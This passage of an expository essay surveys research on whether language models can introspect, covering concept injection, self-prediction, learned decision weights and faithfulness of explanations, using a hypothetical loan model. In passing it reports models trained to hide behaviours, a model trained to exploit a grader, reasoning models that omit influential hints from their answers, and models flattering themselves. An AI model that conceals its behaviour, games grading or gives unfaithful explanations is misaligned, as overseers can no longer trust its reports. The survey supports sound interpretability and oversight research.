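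Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They found little general bias towards "yes", but injections did affect answers to questions worded like the original one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. At one otherwise favourable setting, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent. It still said "yes" more often to the real question at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that there is some genuine detection. Testing only simple factual questions would have led to an overestimate of it.

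The main finding is that the models often detected an injection without identifying the injected concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect related guesses, such as "mountains" when "volcanoes" was injected.

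A model may name an injected concept correctly without introspection, because the injection makes it more likely to produce the injected word in any context. If the word is "love", for example, the model can simply complete "I am thinking about" with it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept far less for injections at middle and later layers. The timing of the guesses also fits this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Qwen seems to have started with a default guess unless the continuing injection pushed it towards the right word.

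Models name an injected concept much more easily if the experimenter supplies the "yes". *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes such a test on two models that use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The evaluators began the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and checked the most likely next word after "The thought is about the word". It was the injected word for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in the other. The paper points out that this result does not establish spontaneous detection.

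Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people notice a reaction in themselves and explain it with whatever seems plausible. The comparison is good, and it suggests that the most informative part of a self-report may be the least reliable. For example, a model's report that something influenced it may be true even if its claim that the influence was an apple is a guess.

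### A circuit that says no

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, detects injections. They used software that breaks activations down into *features*, recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. They found two groups of features that matter, which they call gates and evidence carriers. Gates are active when nothing unusual is happening and push the model to answer "no". Evidence carriers respond to disturbances and reduce the gates' activity. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each of which responds to only some disturbances and contributes very little alone. If together they reduce the gates' activity enough, the model answers "yes".

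The researchers tested this account by changing the gates directly. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they injected nothing but gave the gates the values they have during an injection, the model claimed to detect something in up to 25 per cent of cases. Resetting the gates impaired naming much less. If the researchers supplied the "yes", the model named the concept in 46 per cent of cases with the gates reset, compared with 58 per cent without the reset. Detection and naming therefore use largely separate mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour.

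This mechanism is more elaborate than a rule that reacts to the size of the activations, but many different detectors can still trigger it, and the response is much the same whichever one does.

The ability also depends on training. After pretraining alone, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Training it only to imitate good replies did not have this effect.

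Some later training seems to suppress detection. Models learn to refuse certain requests, and researchers can remove much of this behaviour by deleting a single direction from the activations. When Macar and colleagues did this to Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. If so, a model's denial that something influenced it may partly reflect how its developers taught it to talk about itself.

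### How much depends on the question

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found an even larger gap between a model's answers and the information in its activations. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The text of that exchange was fixed, so the model could not infer the injection from odd wording and had to rely on activations stored from earlier.

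When simply asked, the model said "yes" with a probability of only 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 per cent with an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one.

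They used the *logit lens* to see where the answer was getting lost. This method applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. The probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 per cent in layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

The other prompts don't support the conclusion that the model has self-knowledge and needs only an accurate explanation to express it. A prompt falsely stating that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights worked about as well as the accurate explanation. The best result came from a vague question about whether any concept seemed particularly salient, accompanied by meaningless filler text. Average accuracy with this prompt was 84 per cent on trials with and without injections, where guessing would give 50. In the larger Llama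 3.3 70B, the accurate explanation reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

The vague question may also be easier because a concept that is still active will seem salient, so the model can report it without detecting that anyone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this.

They did find that information about the concept's identity survived. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one, so a greater tendency to say "love" could not produce the right answer. Perfect identification would convey log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The best prompt yielded 1.66 bits when they read the answer from one of the last layers. The model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

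This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection does not tell the model what was injected. They reply that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them as effects of an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot rule this out. The two groups therefore agree that the information is present in the model and differ mainly on how much the model uses it.

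### Telling a thought from a prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a third condition, "gaslight". They put a sentence such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt, followed by another telling the model that everything it wants to say relates to X, but do not intervene on the activations. A model that can recognise interventions on its activations should not report one here.

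Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and no injection, but both also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections. This may be partly because neither option describes a strange instruction. The results were more damaging when Singh and colleagues added a third option, "the prompt was manipulated". Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered, even though the manipulative sentence was in the text. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma 3 27B also failed.

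Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, a paper from September 2026, replies that detecting an irregularity can itself be introspection, provided that the irregularity is internal and the report depends on it. This is a fair point about definitions, but someone who wants to know why a model acted has to be able to tell these cases apart. If the loan model refuses self-employed applicants, the bank needs to know whether the model is following an instruction in the prompt or a habit from training, because each needs a different correction.

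Models that process images can confuse their own activations with what a picture shows. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six models a picture while injecting an unrelated concept, then asked what they saw, whether they had received a thought and what it was about. With a blank grey picture, Gemma 3 27B correctly reported the thought, without claiming to see it, in 35 per cent of trials. When asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in 3 per cent. None of the other models clearly did better when asked about thoughts than when asked for the first word.

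Even Gemma's success was fragile. Its success rate fell from 35 to 3 per cent when the picture showed an object. Doubling the strength of the injection led it to report seeing the concept in about half of the grey pictures. With a differently worded prompt, it made the opposite mistake. When nothing had been injected, it claimed to have received a thought for 93 per cent of pictures, such as "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

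In a maxim, this kind of error would affect the statement of the circumstances. A loan model that associated a certain address with unreliability might report that the application itself looked unreliable, presenting its own association as a fact about the applicant.

### Predicting one's own activations

Two other tests ask models to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' activations, without injecting anything. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences describing good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. For each sentence, they measured how far the model's activations pointed in a chosen direction and labelled the result high or low. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and then had to predict the label for a new one. It did much better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its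 activations.

Singh and colleagues point out that the label may also be obvious from the sentence. If the chosen direction separates good behaviour from bad, the model only has to learn which label goes with which behaviour. They ran two controls. In one, they shuffled the good and bad labels before finding the direction, so that it no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In the other, they used the directions along which the activations varied most and trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the input tokens, before any layer of the model had processed them. The classifier did at least as well as the model.

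They found the same problem in a test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) of conflicts between what a model has learned and what it reads. For example, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt presents evidence that it is Rome. The researchers measured the strength of each belief in the activations, sorted the results into three groups and had the model predict the group. For the strength of the belief in Paris, Llama 3 70B predicted the correct group 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that received only "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, reached 50 per cent. For Gemma 3 27B, the model reached 48 per cent and the classifier 57 per cent.

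These controls do not prove that the models lack access to their activations. An arbitrary direction may be too hard to report, just as most people could not learn to report the activity of a random set of their own neurons. But an outsider with only the inputs could have passed both tests, so passing them is no evidence of privileged access.

### Locating a change

Asking where an injection took place avoids the bias towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which it was. The model had failed their yes-or-no test, but it chose the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Given two sentences with injections of different strengths, it picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time. It succeeded only when the injection was in one of the first few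 layers.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* traces how models do this. Its prompts contain ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept into one of them or none. The model must answer with that word's label or "none", and only the first token of its answer counts, so it cannot use anything it has already written. The researchers kept the concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, so the success rates below are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

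| Model | Found the right word | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The study then looks at *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each model it identifies 32 "gate heads", about 3 or 4 per cent of the total, that affect whether the model reports an injection at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which word it reports. The most telling experiment combined the gate heads' output from a run with an injection into one word and the router heads' output from a run with an injection into another. The models named the word matching the router heads in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials, and the word matching the gate heads in only 3 to 5 per cent.

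Here too, whether a model reports an internal state is thus partly separate from what it reports. Macar and colleagues found that attention heads hardly mattered, but their injection continued into the reply, so the model did not have to carry the information from an earlier word.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues asked how demanding the location test is. They used nine sentences and several versions of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of pretraining. For each version, they compared the model's answer with that of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier they had trained to read the location from the activations.

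Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe found the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model found it 11.1 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. The probe reached 37 per cent even in an untrained network with random weights. The injection leaves an obvious trace, and the model learns during training to use it in an answer. The result also depends on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues injected the concept at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was only 38 per cent.

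Rubin and colleagues do not think this rules out introspection. They argue that a model can report information so close to the surface even if it cannot inspect its computations more generally or explain its reasoning.

### From a concept to a maxim

A maxim connects circumstances, an act and a purpose, whereas an injection adds a single concept. Suppose the bank injected the concept of default while the loan model was reading an application, and the model recommended refusal. If the model then reported a thought about default, it would have identified a concept that was active at the time, but not the circumstances in which it refuses applicants or whether it had refused this one to prevent a default.

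The bank could test for this by extending the experiment to include some applications where the injection changes the recommendation and others where the model would have recommended refusal anyway. It could then ask the model in each case whether the thought of default had made the difference. A model that answered "yes" in both cases would be reporting the thought's presence, not its effect. Lindsey's closest test to this is the prefill experiment, in which the model claimed a word as its own because the right concept had been present.

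Another obstacle is that these experiments mostly measure whether a model detects something unusual, and the maxim the loan model acts on is not unusual for that model. If the applicant's address has influenced its recommendations ever since training, that influence is part of its normal processing, and there is no reason to expect a mechanism like Gemma's gates to respond to it. A model could therefore detect every injected concept and still be unable to report its most settled habits. It might also describe those habits well despite failing all of these tests, because it could have learned about them in some other way.

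In the experiments, some of the models' reports about themselves depend on their activations, so it would be wrong to dismiss all such reports as imitations of how people talk. But some reports also deny influences that are clearly present in the activations, and training can make such denials more common. To test whether a model can report a rule it always follows, researchers have to train a known rule into it and then ask it what the rule is.

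## Whether models know their own dispositions and decision weights

Since 2024, researchers have trained rules of choice into models and then asked about them in conversations that contain no trace of the training.

### Predicting one's own answers

The approach grew out of a simpler test, in which a model predicts an answer it has not yet given. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues showed models a prompt, such as the beginning of a sentence, and asked what the second character of their continuation would be. The models had to reply at once, without writing the continuation first. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 70B on such questions about itself, and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted Llama's answers with accuracy 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

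This suggests that Llama had some information about itself that the training examples did not supply. But even after training, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly only 49.4 per cent of the time, up from 32.6 per cent, and models struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as stories.

A model could pass this test by *self-simulation*, which means computing the answer it would give and then reading off the second character. This gives the answer but not the reason for it, just as looking at the next application can show someone what they will recommend but not why.

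### Tendencies that nobody described

*Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, tested whether models can describe their own general tendencies. The researchers fine-tuned one model on choices between gambles that favoured the riskier option, and another on code with security holes. When asked about these tendencies in a new conversation, the models could often describe them, for instance by stating "The code I write is insecure". The training examples contained no descriptions of these behaviours, so the models were not just repeating one.

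This ability would be valuable to the bank. If its loan model has learned a bias against one part of town from ten thousand old decisions, the model might be able to report the bias, even though none of the files mentions it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would produce such descriptions. They repeated the experiments on open models, including one on a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. They could replace the fine-tuning with a single vector added to the activations at one layer, as in concept injection. With their best vectors, models described their behaviour correctly in all answers about gambles, 87 per cent of answers about code, and 66 and 61 per cent of answers about two secret words. Fine-tuning a single layer had given almost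 the same results.

This suggests that fine-tuning may add roughly the same push towards risk to everything the model computes. That push would make the model choose the risky gamble and also answer "risk" to Bozoukov and colleagues' question of whether it prefers risk or safety. The choice and the report would then have a common cause, and the model could report its preference correctly without examining its choices.

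The vectors for different behaviours also had almost nothing in common. The vector for risky gambles produced correct descriptions of insecure code in at most 22 per cent of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues therefore suspect that models adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different subjects and have no general awareness of what they do.

A constant push stores a maxim poorly, because a maxim applies only in certain circumstances. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes evidence that this kind of self-awareness weakens when a behaviour appears only after a specific trigger. If the loan model were strict only with self-employed applicants from one district, a push towards strictness might lead it to report "I am strict", even though most of its decisions would not be strict.

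### Reporting decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They invented 100 agents with familiar names, each facing one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent's two options always differ in the same five attributes. For each agent, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute and used the weights to work out which option the agent would choose. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The training examples included the options and the choices but not the weights.

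To make a choice, one takes the difference between the options on each attribute, divides it by the attribute's range so that decibels and gallons become comparable, and multiplies it by the weight. The agent chooses option A if the sum is positive:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ > 0, where dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

In one of the prompts, the model has to choose a central vacuum system for Jason Bourne. The table uses the two options from that prompt, with illustrative ranges and weights.

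| Attribute | A | B | Range | Difference (d) | Weight (w) | w × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 700 | −0.47 | −40 | +18.8 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 30 | +0.10 | +80 | +8.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 8 | +0.25 | −20 | −5.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 35 | +0.40 | +50 | +20.0 |
| Filtration (per cent) | 97 | 95 | 10 | +0.20 | −40 | −8.0 |
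| Sum | | | | | | +33.8 |

This Bourne chooses A, because he likes a loud machine with weak suction and a long hose. Someone relying on common sense would assume he wants strong suction. If they got everything else right but entered +40 for suction, the sum would be −3.8 and they would predict B.

A fine-tuned model may not learn exactly the weights that the researchers chose, so they estimated the weights it really used. They gave it 50 new choices for each agent and fitted a logistic regression, which finds the values of β that best account for the model's choices:

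P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅)))

Finally, they showed the model pairs of options and asked it to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without revealing its choice. They averaged ten reports for each agent. The choices and the reports came from separate conversations, so the model could not infer its weights from its earlier choices.

The results are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

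| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the model used and weights the researchers chose | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and used weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, but with reports from the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and used weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row rules out the possibility that the fine-tuned model guessed its weights from common sense. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had as much information about vacuum cleaners as it did afterwards, but its reports were almost unrelated to the weights that the fine-tuned version used. Even so, a correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights.

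For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models a second time on correct reports for 50 of the agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlation was about 0.75, close to the best result for people, about 0.80. At that level, the reports account for a little over half of the variation.

Plunkett and colleagues' third experiment tested whether the training in accurate reporting also improved reports of native weights, meaning those that fine-tuning had not instilled. It used 100 agents who had not appeared in fine-tuning. The model had to decide for itself, for instance, what Jean Valjean wants in a breakfast cereal. The researchers estimated the native weights from 100 choices for each agent. Reported and used weights correlated at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini before the training, and at 0.71 and 0.70 after it.

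This result is encouraging because nobody had given the models the right answers for these agents, but it is harder to interpret than the experiments with random weights. A model's native preferences presumably resemble what people would expect, so an outsider could guess many of them. The third experiment did not compare the models' reports with an outsider's guesses. Part of the gain may also have come from learning to use the scale from −100 to +100 sensibly.

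Even a perfect list of decision weights would not show the purpose for which a model uses each factor. If a loan model reported a weight of −30 for an applicant's address, the report would be useful to the bank, but it would not show whether the model used the address to predict default or for some other purpose.

### Stored self-descriptions

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Causal bypassing is possible here too. The training that taught a model to make Bourne's choices may also have taught it to describe his tastes, and the model could then report its weights by retrieving that description.

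*Me, Myself, and π* describes an experiment in which researchers assigned a random word to each of 500 prompts and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to produce that word as the first or second word of its answer. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be. As a side effect of the fine-tuning, the model became better at these questions, although it had not been trained on them. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to associate the word with the prompt, an association that carried over to questions about the prompt.

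Betley and colleagues' results could have the same explanation, or they could come from a constant vector like the one Bozoukov and colleagues found. A constant vector seems less likely for Plunkett and colleagues' models, because it is hard to see how one vector could supply 500 different weights for 100 agents, whereas a stored description could supply them.

Singh and colleagues call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they agree that it leaves this possibility open. They add that the models' access to their decision weights is privileged only compared with that of an observer who sees a single conversation, not one who can sample many choices.

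One way to test for a stored description would be to interfere with the choice process, for example by suppressing the activations through which hose reach affects the decision. If hose reach then no longer affected the model's choices but the model still reported a weight of +50, the report would not have come from the process that makes the choice.

### Knowledge of oneself and knowledge of models in general

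Binder and colleagues compared models that had learned from different data, Llama and GPT-4o. Llama may also predict itself better simply because it processes the question in the same way as the original prompt. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with close relatives, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values.

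They used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure asks the model which sentence is better English and compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters and found no better match, either for grammar or in a second experiment on predicting words. Most models gave the right answer by both methods, but the two methods agreed poorly on the harder pairs and drew on partly different knowledge.

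This doesn't refute Plunkett and colleagues. Nobody had trained these models to report on themselves, and the probability of a sentence is very different from a preference between vacuum cleaners. But it suggests a control that the experiment on weights lacked, which is to train a copy of GPT-4o on the same 5,000 choices presented as facts about somebody else's behaviour. If the copy reported the weights equally well, the original model's reports would be evidence of learning from examples rather than self-knowledge.

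*Me, Myself, and π* reaches the opposite conclusion. In its four benchmark tasks, models predict a word in their coming answer, predict how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which of several similar questions led to a given answer of theirs, and write clues from which a fresh copy of themselves must guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 50 times). However, the other models mostly came from different families, so similarity could again explain the result.

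The ethical dilemmas are the most relevant to maxims. Let p be the probabilities with which a model chooses each option after reasoning, and q the probabilities it gives when it has to predict that choice immediately. The benchmark measures the gap between them by

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p / q)

which is zero when they are identical. For GPT-5.2, the gap was much smaller for its predictions than for its immediate choices, so the model seemed to know that reasoning would change its mind. But there is another explanation. When the researchers looked inside a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. The question may simply have made the model think harder.

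In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ask whether a model's self-description is about that model at all. They gave twelve models nine existing behavioural tests, which measure such things as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects and how often it lies under pressure. Each test covers many situations, and a model that knows itself should be able to predict in which of them it is more likely to give way or lie.

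The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04 when the researchers gave them just a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general", with the same test questions provided, predicted its own behaviour better, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was better still, at 0.35. The largest recent models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller ones.

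There would be nothing to discover if all models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that random variation in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.04 for a test of knowledge, where all models find the same subjects hard, but up to about 0.97 in tests of how models follow a company's policies while using tools. In the policy tests, the models had a lot to know about themselves, but their reports hardly reflected it.

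The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description. Kant's "dear self" would explain this in a person, but in a model it may just reflect how developers train assistants to talk about themselves.

These results and those of Plunkett and colleagues may both be right. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to read out a property of its next answer because the computation for that answer already contains it. But no single computation contains a rate across many situations, which exists only as a pattern in what the weights make the model do. On this view, fine-tuning can at most give the model a description of the pattern to look up, which would also explain how GPT-4o learned to report Bourne's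 tastes. Most maxims are patterns of this kind, so a model that has never learned a description of its maxim may be able to report only what assistants generally do.

### Training models to report accurately

If models do not report accurately on themselves, developers can try to train them to do so. This requires many questions about the model with known answers, which *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) obtained using established methods for analysing models. One task was to predict how a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B". Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were fully correct in 8.9 per cent of cases before training and 83.4 per cent afterwards. With the same training, Llama 3.1 8B's predictions about Qwen were fully correct in only 58.1 per cent of cases.

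Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. In another task, however, an older relative, Llama 3 8B, described the features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that similarity between models matters more than identity. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that, given the architecture, we should expect a model to interpret activations in its own format more easily, whether or not it can introspect. The trained model also describes an earlier version of itself, because Li and colleagues took their answers from the model as it was before this training.

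Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained models to say which of ten sentences contained an injected concept. The accuracy of a Llama model with one billion parameters, averaged over injection layers and strengths, rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent. They also report that the skill carried over to an untrained task, deciding which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, where average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the trained model's average was barely above chance. But its accuracy at the best combination of layer and strength rose from 49.9 to 100 per cent, so it may have learned something that works under favourable conditions.

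Shenoy, Yang and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt, dealing with whole behaviours, in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a known behaviour into each, such as adding mistakes when a user asks for help with spelling. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes any of the copies describe its behaviour. They tested it on 56 other models, each with a hidden behaviour, whose developers had trained them not to reveal it. An automated investigator using the adapter, with ten guesses per attempt, identified the behaviour in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool.

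When a model had none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter often made it claim one anyway, as one would expect if the adapter had partly learned a list of things to say. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' strict sense.

It also did worse with behaviours that had been in the original model all along. The model reported these in 8 to 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent for behaviours the researchers added after training the adapter. Without the adapter, the same models never reported these behaviours. A bank would therefore find it harder to learn about a bias that the loan model acquired in its earliest training.

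Another of their tests used a model that developers had trained to exploit flaws in a program that grades answers, which led it to adopt dozens of odd habits. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with 2 without it. In terms of a maxim, it reported some of the acts but never the purpose of them all, which was to get high grades. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour for each model, so it had no training in connecting several behaviours to a common purpose.

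All these methods may teach a model which answers to give about itself without teaching it how to work them out. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can install a mechanism for one task without giving the model a general ability. Tang and colleagues, cited by Rubin and colleagues, found that an accurate report about an internal signal can depend on a different signal that usually accompanies it. This was less common after training on cases in which researchers had deliberately changed the internal signal. The bank could similarly include training cases in which income and address favor opposite decisions. Otherwise, its model might learn to cite income when the address was the real influence.

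Blandfort and Pawar found another difficulty when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before it. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that might change it once more. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the training would have to produce a description that stays true after the model has learned it.

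### Why an agent cannot always predict itself

A similar problem arises without any training, whenever an agent can respond to a prediction about itself. Suppose the loan program contains a part that predicts its recommendation for any application x. An engineer adds an instruction to look up the prediction and do the opposite. If P(x) is the predicted recommendation and D(x) the actual one, then

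D(x) = approve, if P(x) = refuse
D(x) = refuse, if P(x) = approve

The prediction is wrong for every application, however good the predictor is. This is a *diagonal argument*, like the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to prove that no general procedure can work out what every program will do. It applies only to agents that can see the prediction and would act against it. If the prediction stayed hidden until the program had made its recommendation, the prediction could be right every time.

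Predicting probabilities also helps. Suppose a model announces that it will refuse an application with probability p, and the announcement changes the true probability to f(p). The announcement is accurate if f(p) = p. At least one such value exists as long as f has no sudden jumps. Herbert Simon applied this fact to published election forecasts in 1954. A model that tended to act against its own forecasts, so that f(p) = 1 − p, could accurately announce a probability of 50 per cent, though that forecast would not be very informative.

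In *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd also argued that even when an agent can predict its decision, no general method can always do so with less work than making the decision. If one could, an agent could use it to predict its own decision and still have time to decide the opposite, which leads to the same contradiction as before. Lloyd thinks this helps to explain why people feel free, since they usually have to deliberate to learn what they will decide.

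To predict even the second character of its answer by simulating itself, a model has to do much of the computation needed to answer. Predicting a story is harder, because writing one takes many passes through the model's layers, and a model that must reply immediately has only one. This may be why Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict longer outputs.

These limits apply to predicting decisions, but an agent can know its rule without predicting what the rule will lead it to do. The contrary loan program can never predict its own recommendations correctly, but it could print its full rule: "when I have a prediction, I will do the opposite". Bourne's five weights could be written in a short list, but predicting which vacuum cleaner he would choose would still require calculating the weighted sum. The limits return when an agent checks whether it follows the rule it has stated, because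 it has to compare the rule with its decisions, and it may have to make those decisions to learn what they are.

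## Whether a model's explanation of a decision names what caused it

A loan officer who asks a model why it refused an application wants to know what decided that application, not what the model tends to do. A model that describes its general tendencies badly might still answer him well, because it can draw on the activations that led to the refusal while it explains. A model could also correctly report that it gives some weight to addresses but fail to say that the address changed the outcome in this case.

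An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process behind the decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that an explanation can have either quality without the other. A model may give a wrong answer and faithfully describe the bad reasoning behind it, or it may defend its answer convincingly with reasons that didn't affect it. For example, "irregular income" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan even if the model based its decision on something else.

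To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know what caused a decision, so they usually introduce a cause themselves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a question about the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". The experimenter inserts the word "secretly" before "stayed". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the model's answer changes, and should not give it as a reason if the answer stays the same.

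### Hints that go unmentioned

In the most common version of this test, the experimenter hints at an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues used cues such as worked examples whose answers were all the same letter. These cues often changed the models' answers, and the models' written reasoning then supported the new answer without mentioning the cue.

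Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that these models also often failed to mention hints that had influenced them. Chen and colleagues still considered written reasoning useful for noticing unwanted behaviour, but not sufficient on its own.

*Lie to Me* (2026) compares what reasoning models write before answering with what they then tell the user. In three models the difference was extreme:

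| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These models almost certainly had access to the hint, since they had just written about it, but they failed to report it. However, a model can mention a hint without recognising that the hint decided its answer. The results also depend on how researchers judge the text. Two automatic methods applied to the same study's data put the overall rate of faithful reasoning at 69.7 and 82.6 per cent.

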